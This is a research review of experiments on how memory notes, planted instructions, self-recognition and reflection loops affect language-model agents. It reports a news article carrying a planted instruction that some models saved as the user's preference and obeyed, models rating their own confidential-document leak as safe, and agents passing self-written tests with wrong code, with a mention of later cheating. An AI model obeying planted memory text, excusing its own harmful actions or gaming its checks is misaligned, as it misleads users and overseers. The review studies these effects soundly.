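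Adding the line "Prefers short, simple answers" increased the share of incomplete answers in all five models. The share rose from 16 to 64 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, from 7 to 23 for DeepSeek V4 Pro, from 9 to 27 for GLM-5.3 Flash, from 4 to 14 for Claude Haiku 5.5 and from 4 to 12 for GPT-6 Luna. Between 78 and 96 percent of the incomplete answers gave no sign that anything was missing. The user had asked for brevity in general, but had never asked the models to leave out carbon monoxide.

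But a preference for short answers is close to an instruction, so the models may simply have been obeying it. To test this, Cahyono replaced it with a description of the user as anxious and bad with numbers, which contains no request. Compared with three irrelevant lines, this description still increased omissions by 12 percentage points in DeepSeek, 10 in Gemini and 7 in Haiku, with no clear effect in the other two models. The control was necessary because irrelevant lines alone raised Gemini's omission rate from 16 to 28 percent. In its visible reasoning, DeepSeek decided to leave something out for the user's sake in 78 percent of cases with the anxious user, compared with 1 percent when the memory held only the facts of the case.

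Even with the notes, the models still tended to use their space for what mattered most, as they had been trained to. Across all answers with a stored preference or trait, Gemini kept 70 percent of the essential items, down from 88, and only 23 percent of the merely useful ones, down from 45. Across all the models, the notes increased omissions by 14 percentage points, but by only 3 when Cahyono compared answers of equal length. The notes therefore caused omissions mostly by making answers shorter.

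A preference could have this effect even if the user never held it. Cahyono had the models summarize a news article containing an added instruction for AI assistants to remember that the user wanted very short answers and no warnings. Gemini and DeepSeek saved this as the user's preference every time. In later sessions, 93 percent of Gemini's answers and 84 percent of DeepSeek's lacked something essential, and Gemini's median answer shrank from 482 words to 4. On questions that depend on the user's priorities, such as which kind of life insurance to buy, Gemini chose for the user without laying out the trade-off in 80 percent of cases, and DeepSeek did so in 95 percent. Neither had ever done this with neutral memory. Haiku never saved the planted instruction, and neither its answers nor GPT-6 Luna's changed.

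The planted line doesn't mention making decisions for people, yet it affected that behavior, which is the pattern the first of the five tests is meant to detect. But derived motivation explains this well enough, because a model trying to satisfy a user who hates long answers will drop the trade-offs along with the warnings. Whether users come to harm is also uncertain. When Cahyono had a language model play the user and decide what to do, its plans were hardly worse after the shortened answers, apparently because it filled the gaps from its own knowledge.

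### When a prompt asks for a different character

The requests that overrode the defaults in these studies were ones a helpful assistant might reasonably grant. In *Steer Model beyond Assistant*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) instead asked for behavior that conflicts with being a capable, helpful assistant. They put the request in the system prompt, the developer's standing text at the start of the context, where many products also load memories.

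Models often behaved as they had been trained to, even when the prompt told them otherwise. Qwen-2.5-14B solved 91 percent of a set of school problems when the system prompt told it to play a student who is poor at math, and 92.5 percent when told to play a strong student. Llama-3.1-8B, told to answer only questions in one specialist field, refused just 18 percent of the questions outside it. But Olmo-3.1-32B solved only 19 percent of the problems as the weak student, so this resistance comes from how a particular model was trained and is not common to all language models. Dong and colleagues tested only open-weight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may be better at playing assigned roles.

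Dong and colleagues also showed that a prompt can have an effect that the output hides. Before a model's scores for the next token become probabilities, they are called logits. Let z_sys be the logits with the special system prompt and z_def the logits with an ordinary one, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The method exaggerates the difference between them:

p_α = softmax(z_sys + α(z_sys − z_def)),

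where softmax turns the scores into probabilities and α sets the strength. At α = 0, the model behaves as usual.

Suppose the correct digit leads a wrong one by 6 points with the ordinary prompt and by 1 point when the model plays a weak student. The experimenters always took the most probable token, so the model would still give the correct digit and seem to have ignored its role. Amplifying the prompt's effect with α = 1 changes the lead to 1 + (1 − 6) = −4, and the wrong digit wins. In the experiment, Qwen-2.5-14B's score as the weak student fell from 91 to 31.5 percent at α = 1 and to 11 percent at α = 2. Its score as the strong student also fell, to 75.5 percent at α = 2, so some of the weak student's decline was general damage. Even so, the prompt had clearly moved the model toward the role before amplification. A memory note that seems to have no effect could likewise be shifting probabilities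 without changing the output.

Opinions were easier to change than competence, and the same Qwen model that did not fail at arithmetic readily gave different opinions. Dong and colleagues also tested whether persona statements would shift a model's answers to questions about personality, politics, ethics and risk. On a scale from 0 to 1, the unamplified models scored between 0.60 and 0.83 with one statement and between 0.85 and 0.93 with five.

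### Why deference on facts doesn't settle the matter for values

A model can change its answer about a fact without changing its aims, so these results are weak evidence that models defer to their context in general, or that a note about values would work as well as a note about a film director. For example, an assistant that tries to give the answer its user wants will copy from a document it takes to be the user's chosen source, and will ignore the document when told that it may contain errors, with the same aim in both cases. A note that tells the assistant to stop caring whether its answers are true would have to change that aim.

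The reasons for changing a factual answer also differ from the reasons for changing a value. A document can be evidence that the trained answer is wrong, and a model that changes its answer because of good evidence is working properly. The sentence "This user dislikes warnings" is not evidence that warnings are unimportant, and it is a reason to leave them out only if the model already wants to please this user.

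The published figures also can't be compared across studies. DeepSeek V3 was the model most likely to resist a false fact after giving its own answer, while DeepSeek V4 Pro accepted a planted preference every time. The difference might be due to the model version, to whether the text concerned a fact or a preference, or to whether it flatly contradicted the model or made a polite request.

A proper comparison would use the same model and the same kind of note for both. The experimenter would first measure how reliably the model shows each default d, such as naming the right director or including a safety warning. She would then add either a note n against the default or an irrelevant note m of the same length, since Cahyono found that irrelevant text can have its own effect. With c for the rest of the context, the note's influence is

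Δ = logit p_θ(d | c, m) − logit p_θ(d | c, n), where logit p = ln(p / (1 − p)).

This scale gives more weight to a fall from a firmer default. A fall from 99 to 90 percent counts as 2.4, while a fall from 55 to 46 percent counts as only 0.4.

To compare how easily retrieved text overrides facts and dispositions, a researcher would need examples of each that training had instilled about equally well, which is the hardest part. Page views give a rough idea of how often a fact appeared in training, but no similar count exists for a habit of giving warnings. One solution is to train the model on an invented fact and an invented habit, with the same number of examples for each.

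The wording of the note should also vary, because a model might respond to only one kind of appeal. "The user dislikes warnings" appeals to the model's helpfulness, "Give no warnings" to its obedience, and "Warnings do no good" to its beliefs. The experiment should score the model's behavior over several tasks rather than its stated opinions, which Dong and colleagues' results suggest change easily. The same design could test whether a model follows standing goals that an earlier instance wrote down, or whether a safety prompt overrides fine-tuned behavior.

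If Δ were about equal for facts and values, deference would look like one general tendency, and the factual experiments would be a fair guide to what notes can do. If notes easily changed a model's factual answers and manner but hardly affected its honesty or concern for safety, the maintainer could still expect her note about dependencies to work, since a helpful agent would not object to following it.

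## Do models recognize and favor text they wrote earlier?

Most of the notes in the previous experiments came from users or experimenters. But a memory file often holds text that an earlier instance of the same model wrote, which would matter if models favored their own writing. Suppose Tuesday's instance finds two notes in the maintainer's project. Monday's instance wrote one recommending a small helper function, and another company's agent wrote one recommending a package. Tuesday's instance might be able to tell which note its own model wrote. It might also rate that note as better advice, or follow it when writing the code.

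Researchers use "self-recognition" for a model's ability to tell its own text from text by others, and "self-preference" for its tendency to rate its own text higher. Reliance, meaning that the model acts on the text, is separate from both. A model could prefer its own notes without recognizing them, because it rates that style highly, or recognize them and give them no special weight.

### How researchers measure recognition and preference

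In a paired recognition test, the model sees one text of its own and one by someone else and has to pick its own, so guessing is right 50 percent of the time. In a single-text test, the model says whether it wrote a given text, so the result also depends on how readily it claims authorship, whoever wrote the text. Preference tests are usually blind, meaning the model rates texts or chooses the better of two without being told who wrote them.

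Blind scores are hard to interpret because a strong model may prefer its own answers for the good reason that they are better. Familiarity is another problem. Researchers measure it by perplexity,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ log p_θ(token_i | earlier tokens)),

which is low when the model would have predicted the N tokens of the text easily. A model's own output usually has low perplexity for that model. A judge that likes predictable text will therefore favor its own, but it would favor equally predictable text from anyone else. Style causes similar trouble, since a habitual phrase or layout can give away the author.

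### The claimed link between recognition and preference

The claim that models favor their own text because they recognize it comes from *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024). GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a small Llama 2 model summarized news articles, then compared their own summaries with each other's and with human ones. In these comparisons, GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5 percent accuracy. When shown a single summary and asked whether it had written it, GPT-4 nearly always answered no, while the other two tended to answer yes whatever the source. The models generally preferred their own summaries, but when the researchers swapped the order of the two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its preference 25 percent of the time and Llama 2 89 percent of the time. The reported scores therefore average both orders.

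Panickssery and colleagues then fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognize their own summaries. Training on 500 articles raised accuracy above 90 percent, and the models' preference for their own summaries rose roughly linearly with their ability to recognize them. The judges did not prefer the fine-tuned models' summaries to those of the original models, so the training had not simply produced better writing.

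As a control, Panickssery and colleagues trained other copies on unrelated tasks, such as comparing the length or vowel count of two summaries. The recognition and preference scores of these copies fell on the same line. The unrelated training may have incidentally changed recognition, which then changed preference. But fine-tuning for recognition also made the models more confident in their choices between pairs, and such a general change could move both scores at once. The researchers accept that the correlation alone doesn't prove that recognition causes preference.

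### Recognition in later models

Other tests of recognition gave mixed results. In *Self-Recognition in Language Models* (Davidson and colleagues, 2024), models wrote "security questions" meant to reveal which model had answered them, then tried to pick out their own answers. Some models were more than 90 percent accurate on some questions, often when an answer had a refusal, a distinctive opening or unusual formatting. Models did no better with their own questions than with questions from other models, which is evidence against their having private knowledge of how they would answer.

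Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thyself?*, found little sign that ten more recent models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, recognize their own text. When asked whether they had written a text, the models were right on average 82.1 percent of the time for texts of about 100 words and 72.3 percent for texts of about 500. Always answering "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time, because each model wrote a tenth of the texts. When the models had to name the author from a list of ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, no better than chance. For the longer texts, 97.7 percent of their guesses named a GPT or Claude model, and their stated reasons often associated good writing with those families.

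These tests used single texts, so they contradict the paired results from 2024 less directly than they seem to. In one case, GPT-5's reasoning leaned toward "no" on the grounds that claiming authorship without certainty was unwise. A model trained to avoid uncertain claims could fail such a test even if it can recognize its own text.

Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, avoided this problem by measuring the entropy of a model's next-token predictions, which doesn't require the model to report anything. Entropy, H = −Σ p log p, is low when the model gives nearly all the probability to a few tokens. Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct read answers to the same twenty prompts from itself and from four other models, and its predictions had lower entropy on its own answers. The other four models showed the same pattern with their own answers. The effect was absent in models of about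 2 billion parameters and in the version of Llama that had not yet been trained as an assistant.

For Llama, the effect persisted when Asvin G. and Lindsey presented the text as a user's message or as plain text. This matters for notes because a harness usually loads them as text to read, not as something the model just said. However, they tested only simple prompts and older models, and they don't know how the effect behaves when an agent's own output alternates with tool results and retrieved files.

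A model that responds differently to its own text may still be unable to identify that text as its own. Asvin G. and Lindsey also inserted the opening words of some of Llama's answers, then asked the model whether anyone had done so. They could reverse its judgment by replacing its stored representation of the question just before it replied. This replacement didn't work through the internal signals that track surprise and entropy, so the explicit judgment seems to depend on a different mechanism.

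*Inspection and Control of Self-Generated-Text Recognition Ability in Llama3-8b-Instruct* (Ackerman and Panickssery, 2024) studies a smaller model. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts a text, was a poor guide to whether this model would claim to have written it. But Ackerman and Panickssery found a "self" vector, a direction in the model's internal activity, that could make it claim or deny authorship. They call adding such a vector to the model's representation of a text "coloring," which changes how the model perceives the text while leaving the words the same.

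### How much of the preference survives better controls

When a judge prefers its own wrong answer to a correct one, the choice looks like favoritism, but a judge that could not solve the problem may also be guessing. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two by replacing the judge's inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model:

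Δs = P(votes for its own inferior answer) − P(votes for another model's inferior answer),

with the same better answer as the rival in both cases. On a multiple-choice knowledge test, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own wrong answers 62 percent of the time. It also voted for other models' wrong answers about 43 percent of the time, so only 19 points are left to count as self-preference.

Across reproductions of four earlier studies, this control accounted for 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. The evidence of self-preference was weakest for the news summaries from 2024. GPT-4 voted for its own weaker summaries 18 to 23 percentage points less often than for other models' weaker summaries, and GPT-3.5 was similar. This result depends partly on GPT-5's judgments of which summaries were weaker. It still removes most of the reason to think that these two models favored their own summaries,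 though Roytburg and colleagues did not repeat the fine-tuning test.

Some preference remains, especially in larger models. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) had already found that strong models favor their own answers mostly because those answers are right, but that when they are wrong, they favor themselves more often than weaker models do. Researchers disagree about whether familiarity explains the remaining preference. Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri's *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) attributes self-preference to low perplexity, since judges favored predictable text whether or not they had written it.

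*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) compared only outputs that were highly predictable to the judge. It found clear self-preference on coding tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means none) but almost none on health questions (1.03). In coding, the ratio was 1.88 for outputs the judge recognized as its own. This is the best recent support for the original link between recognition and preference, although a judge may also be more likely to label an output as its own if it rates that output highly.

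In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) removed writing style as a cue by having ten models each choose twenty story elements from a fixed list of 200 sentences instead of writing their own. A simple classifier could still identify the model from its choices half the time, against 10 percent by chance. The models then scored all the selections on a seven-point scale without being told which model had made each one. Two models barely distinguished between the selections, each giving at least 81 percent of its ratings to just two neighboring scores. The other eight scored their own selections 0.003 points higher on average, after adjustment for the quality of the selections and the strictness of each judge.

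### What an authorship label does

The same researchers then labeled each selection for the judge as "your own selection" or "another language model", and half the labels were true. The selections in each pair had received nearly equal blind scores. A selection scored 0.43 points higher on average when it was labeled as the judge's own, and which model had actually made it had no measurable effect. All ten judges favored selections labeled as their own, but in different ways. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its scores for selections labeled as its own and didn't change the others, while GPT-5.5 lowered its scores for selections labeled as another model's.

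When Chae and colleagues repeated the test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall scores by about 0.2 on a ten-point scale but lowered feasibility scores.

When labels use real model names, the models' reputations also affect the scores. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (Saraf and colleagues, 2025), the label "Claude" raised scores and "Gemini" lowered them, regardless of which model wrote the text. Gemini was among the judges that gave large bonuses to text labeled "Claude", which self-preference doesn't explain.

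An authorship label can be just part of a filename, and a memory system might well put one there. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026) reports that the effect of such labels on a model's scores varies from document to document. Claude gave a text about chess a higher score when the label named a rival model, while Gemini gave a different text a lower score when the label named a rival. A harness that names a folder after the agent may therefore change how an instance judges the notes inside it, but the direction of the change would be hard to predict.

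### Judging its own actions

Agents also review their own work, as when a coding agent checks its patch before submitting it. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to rate the same code patches and computer actions in two settings. In one, the patch or action appeared in a new conversation as part of the user's message. In the other, it appeared as the model's own earlier turn, and the user then asked for a rating.

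The models were more lenient in the second setting, especially toward bad work. In one test, they were five times as likely to approve a patch that contained a security flaw planted through a comment in the code. In a few simulations, Claude Opus 4 rated the risk of leaking a confidential document at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Giving the model more room to reason didn't reliably reduce this leniency.

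Telling the models that they had written the patch, while keeping it in the user's message, had little effect. Ratings with different stated authors typically stayed within half a point of each other on a ten-point scale. This does not necessarily contradict Chae and colleagues, since their shift of 0.43 on a seven-point scale was also small, and judgments about stories are probably easier to sway than judgments about security flaws. The much larger effect appeared only when the action was in the model's own turn. It was strongest when that model had really produced the action, and often vanished when the researchers inserted another model's work there.

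Memory systems differ on this point. If the maintainer reopens Monday's session, the harness restores the old conversation, with the agent's actions in the agent's own turns, and the instance may judge Monday's date code too leniently. If she starts a new session that loads a notes file, the notes arrive as text to read, which is closer to the setting in which Khullar and colleagues found little leniency. They did not study sessions long enough for the harness to summarize, where the distinction is less clear.

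### When someone else wrote the model's words

A memory file can also contain lines that the model never wrote. The closest experiments involve prefilling, in which a researcher writes part of the model's side of a conversation and lets the model continue. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, first found harmless questions, such as whether a model preferred indie or blockbuster games, that the model answered the same way across seven wordings. They inserted text arguing for the opposite answer in the model's reasoning, at the start of its reply or as a complete earlier reply. Afterwards they asked the model whether the words were its own.

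Claude Opus 4.5 disowned 9 to 35 percent of these insertions, depending on where they appeared, and never disowned its own text. It did better with stronger prompting, but warning models beforehand also led them to disown text they had written. Models hardly ever raised the matter unless asked. In ordinary conversations with replaced turns, only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 ever did.

Models often returned to their usual answer without noticing anything wrong. When the insertion was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 did this in 28 percent of cases, and it disowned the reply but still went along with it in only 4 percent. Having another model rephrase the inserted reasoning made Anthropic's models much more likely to disown it, but had little consistent effect on whether they followed it. That depended instead on whether the reasoning went against the model's own preference.

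Some of the apparent recognition in longer coding tasks came from accidental cues. The test software had left hidden formatting tags in some messages, and Claude Opus 4.5 cited them as evidence that the text was not its own. Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim work that had succeeded. An instance that disowns a note may therefore be reacting to how the software formatted it, or to the advice having turned out badly.

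### Three reasons to trust a note

Tuesday's instance could rely on Monday's note because the style is familiar, because the harness labels the note as the agent's own memory, or because the model tends to follow any reasonable text in its context. Who actually wrote the note can't have a separate effect, since the model's output depends only on its weights and its context.

The experiments separate these explanations to different degrees. Chae and colleagues separate the label from the real source and find that only the label affects the score, but a model can rate a note highly without acting on it. Khullar and colleagues separate telling a model that it wrote a text from placing the text in the model's own turn, but they also measure ratings. The prefill experiments come closest to measuring whether a model relies on a text, and they found that a style unlike the model's own made little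 difference. However, they test trivial preferences, and the text is in the model's own turn instead of a file. Panickssery and colleagues' fine-tuning test doesn't separate the explanations at all, because it has no condition in which a model acts on what it reads.

Gemini and DeepSeek saved the planted preference for short answers in memory and then followed it. They may have done so because it was in their own memory or because it read like a request from the user. The simplest explanation is that they were following an instruction, since models also readily followed documents and preferences that nobody had presented as the models' own.

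A direct test would keep the advice the same and vary the rest. Let F(s, l) be the share of episodes in which an instance follows a note with style s and label l. Then

label effect = F(own style, "your note") − F(own style, "another agent's note"),
style effect = F(own style, no label) − F(paraphrase, no label),

where a different model writes the paraphrase. How often the instance follows a paraphrased note labeled as another agent's, compared with how often it would do the same thing with no note, shows the pull of any text in its context. The advice should sometimes be bad, because an instance that follows only good advice may be judging the advice and not the author.

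The answer would affect how people protect memory files. If instances trust a familiar style, an intruder has to imitate it, and the trust may weaken when the maintainer switches to a different model. It might weaken less if the new model is from the same product line, since *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites studies in which judges favored models from their own family or models that behave similarly. If instances trust the label, they will also trust a file from anyone who can save one in the right folder. If instances follow any reasonable text they find, hiding the author's name wouldn't protect them, and the maintainer would have to control what goes into the file.

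## Do written reflections and skill libraries change an agent's aims or only its methods?

An agent that fails at a task can write down what went wrong and read the note before it tries again. If it then does better, it may have learned a better method, or the note may have changed what it is trying to achieve. The developers of such systems wanted better methods and measured success on fixed tasks, so their results are good evidence about methods. Finding out whether aims changed requires looking at how the systems work, especially who decides what counts as success.

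### Learning from written reflections

Ordinary reinforcement learning changes a model's weights. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, left the weights alone and changed the context instead, an approach they call verbal reinforcement learning. It works as follows:

1. The agent attempts the task with any earlier reflections in its context.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often with only a pass or a fail.
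3. After a failure, a language model reads the record of the attempt and writes a short reflection on what went wrong and what to do instead.
4. The harness stores the reflection, resets the task and starts a new attempt.

The loop ends when the evaluator accepts an attempt or the attempts run out. If m_t is the stored text at attempt t, τ_t the record of that attempt and E the evaluator, then

τ_t ~ p_θ(· | task, m_t), r_t = E(τ_t), m_{t+1} = m_t + reflection(τ_t, r_t, m_t).

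The weights θ stay the same throughout. (Developers can also train a model on its reflections, which a later section covers.) The harness usually keeps only the latest one to three reflections so they fit in the context. Each attempt is a new episode, and only the reflections carry over from previous ones.

In one simulated household task, the agent had to examine a mug with a desk lamp. It saw both on desk 1, picked up the mug, walked to desk 2 and tried to switch on a lamp that wasn't there. In its reflection, the agent wrote that it should have looked for the lamp before the mug, and that the lamp was on desk 1. On the second attempt it went to desk 1, took the mug and turned on the lamp. The lamp's location helped, but the advice about the order was evidently unnecessary, since the successful attempt also began with the mug. The goal was the same both times because the harness supplied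 it again.

An agent running on GPT-3 that wrote reflections completed 130 of 134 household tasks within twelve attempts. That was 22 percentage points more than an agent that retried without reflecting, which stopped improving after six or seven attempts. In coding, GPT-4 solved 80.1 percent of HumanEval, a set of short Python problems, on its own and 91.0 percent with reflections. The coding agent evaluated its solutions with tests it wrote itself.

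Shinn and colleagues then tested the system with parts removed on fifty hard problems in Rust, another programming language. GPT-4 alone solved 60 percent of them, and adding both tests and reflections raised that to 68 percent. Adding only tests left it at 60 percent, while adding only reflections lowered it to 52 percent, because without tests the model couldn't detect when its code was already right and introduced errors when it kept editing. So a reflection seems to help only if the score it is based on is fairly reliable.

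The same weakness appeared on MBPP, a second set of Python problems, where reflections lowered the success rate from 80.1 to 77.1 percent. Of the solutions that passed the agent's own tests, 16.3 percent were wrong, compared with 1.4 percent on HumanEval. The agent submitted these wrong solutions because its own tests were its only measure of success. Reflections also failed to help in a simulated online shop, where the researchers stopped after four attempts at each of 100 purchases. They concluded that the method works poorly on tasks that need a lot of exploration.

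Developers still use Reflexion's method. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes an agent that writes a plan whenever an action scores zero and keeps at most three such plans. The method's main limitation is that the lessons don't accumulate. *Agentic Learner with Grow-and-Refine Multimodal Semantic Memory* (2025) criticizes Reflexion and similar methods for building a context that serves only a single interaction.

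### Voyager's library of programs

In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write programs to play Minecraft, a video game in which players gather materials and craft them into better tools. The system was designed to learn lessons that carry over to other tasks. One copy of GPT-4, called the automatic curriculum, proposes the next task based on the player's possessions and surroundings and on lists of completed and failed tasks. Another copy writes a program for the task, and a third checks the result and suggests corrections. After four failed rounds, Voyager moves on to a different task.

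Programs that work go into a skill library under names such as "craftStoneShovel". For each new task, the harness retrieves the five programs whose descriptions best match it. New programs can call old ones, so complicated skills build on simple ones.

Within 160 rounds of prompting, Voyager found 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as the agents it was compared with. It made its first wooden tool after 6 rounds on average, while AutoGPT, another agent program, needed 92. Replacing the curriculum with randomly chosen tasks cut the number of items by 93 percent, and removing the copy that checks results cut it by 73 percent. Without the skill library, Voyager made wooden and stone tools about as quickly, but it needed 29 rounds instead of 21 for iron tools and never made a diamond one. The full system made a diamond tool in only one of three runs, so the difference in diamond tools could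 be luck.

In the most useful test for the question of aims, Wang and colleagues put Voyager in a new world with an empty inventory and gave it four tasks, such as making a compass. Voyager completed each task in all three runs, taking 18 to 21 rounds on average. Without its library, it took 26 to 36 and failed once. AutoGPT completed none of the tasks on its own, but with Voyager's library it completed three of the four at least once. The library's programs therefore helped a different agent with tasks that neither agent had chosen, as one would expect of stored methods.

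### Cases, playbooks and strategies

Later systems store other kinds of experience and put more effort into choosing what the model reads. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) saves cases. Each case records a task, the agent's plan and whether the plan succeeded, written (s, a, r) for state, action and reward. When a new task arrives, the harness retrieves several old cases for GPT-4.1 to read before planning.

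The researchers describe this with an extended Markov decision process. The standard version is a model of decisions made in sequence, with a set of states S, a set of actions A, the probabilities P of moving between states, a reward function R and a discount γ for later rewards. Zhou and colleagues add a memory M of past cases. The agent's behavior is then

π(a | s, M) = Σ_c μ(c | s, M) p_θ(a | s, c),

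where μ is the probability of retrieving case c and p_θ is the language model, whose weights don't change. The agent improves by adding cases and by learning a better μ. For the second, a small neural network estimates Q(s, c), the probability that the agent will succeed at task s if it reads case c, and the harness retrieves the cases with the highest estimates. A simpler version retrieves the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one.

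On seven sets of questions that require web research, the average score for overlap with the correct answers rose from 59.9 with no cases to 64.5 with four. With thirty-two cases it was 63.9, so adding more cases didn't help. Cases from four of the sets also raised scores on the other three by 4.7 to 9.6 points. Over five passes through the questions, accuracy rose from 80.5 to 85.4 percent with the learned retrieval, but it also rose from 78.7 to 84.5 percent with no case memory, so most of the improvement must have had a cause other than the case memory.

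A system that stores lessons in a text file can lose accuracy when the model rewrites the whole file after each task. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) describes a run of an earlier system in which the file had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7 percent. At the next rewrite, the model shrank the file to 122 tokens and accuracy fell to 57.1 percent, lower than the 63.7 percent the agent achieved with no file.

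The ACE system keeps a playbook of separate entries. Each entry holds one strategy, concept or common mistake, with counts of how often the agent marked it helpful or harmful. One copy of the model attempts tasks, another draws lessons from the attempts, and a third turns the lessons into small edits. Ordinary code then merges the edits into the playbook, and the system removes near-duplicate entries.

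In AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated applications such as email, the playbook raised the average score of DeepSeek-V3.1 from 42.4 to 59.4 percent. The score still reached 57.2 percent when the model drawing the lessons wasn't given the correct answers and saw only whether the agent's code had worked. In a financial labeling task with no such feedback, however, a playbook updated after every question lowered accuracy from 70.7 to 67.3 percent. Zhang and colleagues think misleading signals had filled the playbook with bad lessons.

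*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) stores short strategies and never deletes them. Each has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. A language model judges whether each attempt succeeded, without seeing a correct answer, and the system draws lessons from both successes and failures. For each new task, it retrieves the closest strategies and adds them to the agent's system instruction.

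On a set of web-browsing tasks, these strategies raised the success rate of Gemini 2.5 Flash from 40.5 to 48.8 percent and that of Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 41.7 to 46.3 percent. On real software faults, Gemini 2.5 Flash improved from 34.2 to 38.8 percent. Some of the improvement came from lessons drawn from failures. On the shopping tasks, Gemini's success rate was 46.5 percent with lessons from successes alone and 49.7 percent with both. The judge was right about only 72.7 percent of those attempts, but in simulations a judge with 90 percent accuracy gave similar results. Mistaken scores did less damage here than in the financial task, perhaps because most of the judge's verdicts were still correct.

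Two 2026 papers continue this line of research. *Meta Context Engineering via Agentic Skill Evolution* cites Reflexion as a predecessor, and *Unified Context Evolution for LLM Agents* cites ACE and MemRL. Like Memento, MemRL applies reinforcement learning to an agent's memory of past episodes while the agent is in use.

### Where the aim comes from

*A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) identifies feedback and memory as the two mechanisms by which agents improve through experience. In most of these systems, the task prompt and the feedback set the aim, and the memory stores methods for achieving it. In the formula for Memento, for example, the memory M affects which action the agent takes, but the reward function R doesn't depend on M, so no stored case can change which answers count as correct.

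A fixed reward doesn't guarantee a fixed aim, though. The language model's input doesn't include R. It includes a task and some notes, which the model's training disposes it to follow. If the notes led it to pursue something else, R would stay the same and the agent would score worse. R does provide a form of correction. In ACE, an entry that distracts the agent from its task should collect "harmful" marks, as long as the feedback is reliable. ReasoningBank lacks this correction because it never removes a strategy, although a later strategy might contradict a bad one.

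The correction also can't be better than the evaluator. When an agent writes its own tests, as in Reflexion's coding experiments, passing those tests becomes its working target. Notes from test repairs can later lead to cheating, as the next section describes.

Voyager chooses its own tasks, but the researchers supplied the purpose those tasks serve. GPT-4 proposes each task, such as making a stone shovel, partly on the basis of lists of completed and failed tasks. The researchers began its curriculum prompt with an "ultimate goal" of discovering and accomplishing as many different things as possible and becoming the best Minecraft player in the world. They also instructed GPT-4 to propose new and interesting tasks, look for rare resources and avoid building. *VoyagerVision* (2025) notes that Voyager concentrates on collecting resources, from wood up to diamond. If the goal were changed to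 building a village, GPT-4 would probably propose very different tasks from the same records, though Wang and colleagues did not try this.

A lesson worded as a priority is a more serious exception. "The lamp is on desk 1" is useful only to an agent that wants the lamp, whereas "Accuracy matters more than speed" ranks two things an agent might care about and applies to any task. The formats of ReasoningBank strategies and ACE entries both allow such a sentence. Because ReasoningBank adds its strategies to the system instruction, a priority written by the agent would appear alongside the developer's, and the model might give both the same weight.

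Memento's learned retrieval could pass on a priority without any sentence stating it. If users rewarded short plans, the small network that selects cases would learn to retrieve ones with short plans, and the model would imitate them. Someone who read the whole case bank would find both long and short plans but no stated preference, because the preference would be in the network's weights.

### From a method to a rule in three reflections

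Suppose the maintainer's harness runs a reflection loop and counts a change as successful if it passes the tests and she accepts it. She wants few dependencies but hasn't said so.

A user asks an agent for a feature that reads configuration files. The agent installs a popular parser, which brings in six other packages, and the user rejects the change. The agent writes, "The parser added six other packages and the change was rejected. Write the parser by hand." It then writes one by hand, and the user accepts the result.

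Next she asks for colored text in the program's output. The note about parsers doesn't seem relevant, so the agent installs a small package. She rejects that too. The agent writes, "Two changes were rejected for adding packages. Check what the language's standard library can do before installing anything."

Then she asks for a way to export spreadsheets. The agent checks the standard library, finds nothing suitable, installs a package and gets another rejection. This time it writes, "Keep dependencies few, even if the work takes longer."

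"Write the parser by hand" and "Check the standard library" are both methods, the first for one task and the second for many. "Keep dependencies few" gives the agent an aim and a tradeoff to accept, but leaves the method open. The earlier test of whether an aim changes the choice of means would distinguish this note from a method. In that test, the handwritten parser needs more packages than the ready-made one. An agent with only the note about parsers would still write its own, while an agent with the note about dependencies should install the ready-made one.

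The closest published example shows a change only in methods. Ouyang and colleagues traced how an agent's strategy for finding a user's information on a website changed as the agent gained experience. At first it was a procedure for finding the right navigation links. Later versions added rechecking identifiers, then using search and filters to make sure nothing was missing, and finally checking against the task's requirements. The advice became more general, but every version was about completing the task, and none ranked one value above another. This is also a single case, which the researchers picked as an illustration.

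Even the maintainer's rule gets its force from something else. The agent wrote it because she had rejected three changes, and follows it because training disposes the agent to produce work that users accept. If she stopped caring about dependencies, the agent would lose its reason for the rule but might never find out. Because it follows the rule, it installs no packages for her to accept, and every handwritten solution she approves looks like further support for the rule. In ACE, the entry would keep collecting helpful marks. In a loop that keeps only the latest reflection, as Reflexion did for coding, the rule would remain after the record of her rejections was gone. A successor instance would then read "Keep dependencies few" without the reason for it or any sign that the reason might no longer hold.

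The rule would then outlast the score that produced it, which is the strongest sense in which such a reflection loop could create a new aim. But persistence alone doesn't distinguish an aim from an untested belief, which can persist in the same way. An agent that has wrongly noted that a tool is broken will stop using the tool and never discover that it works.

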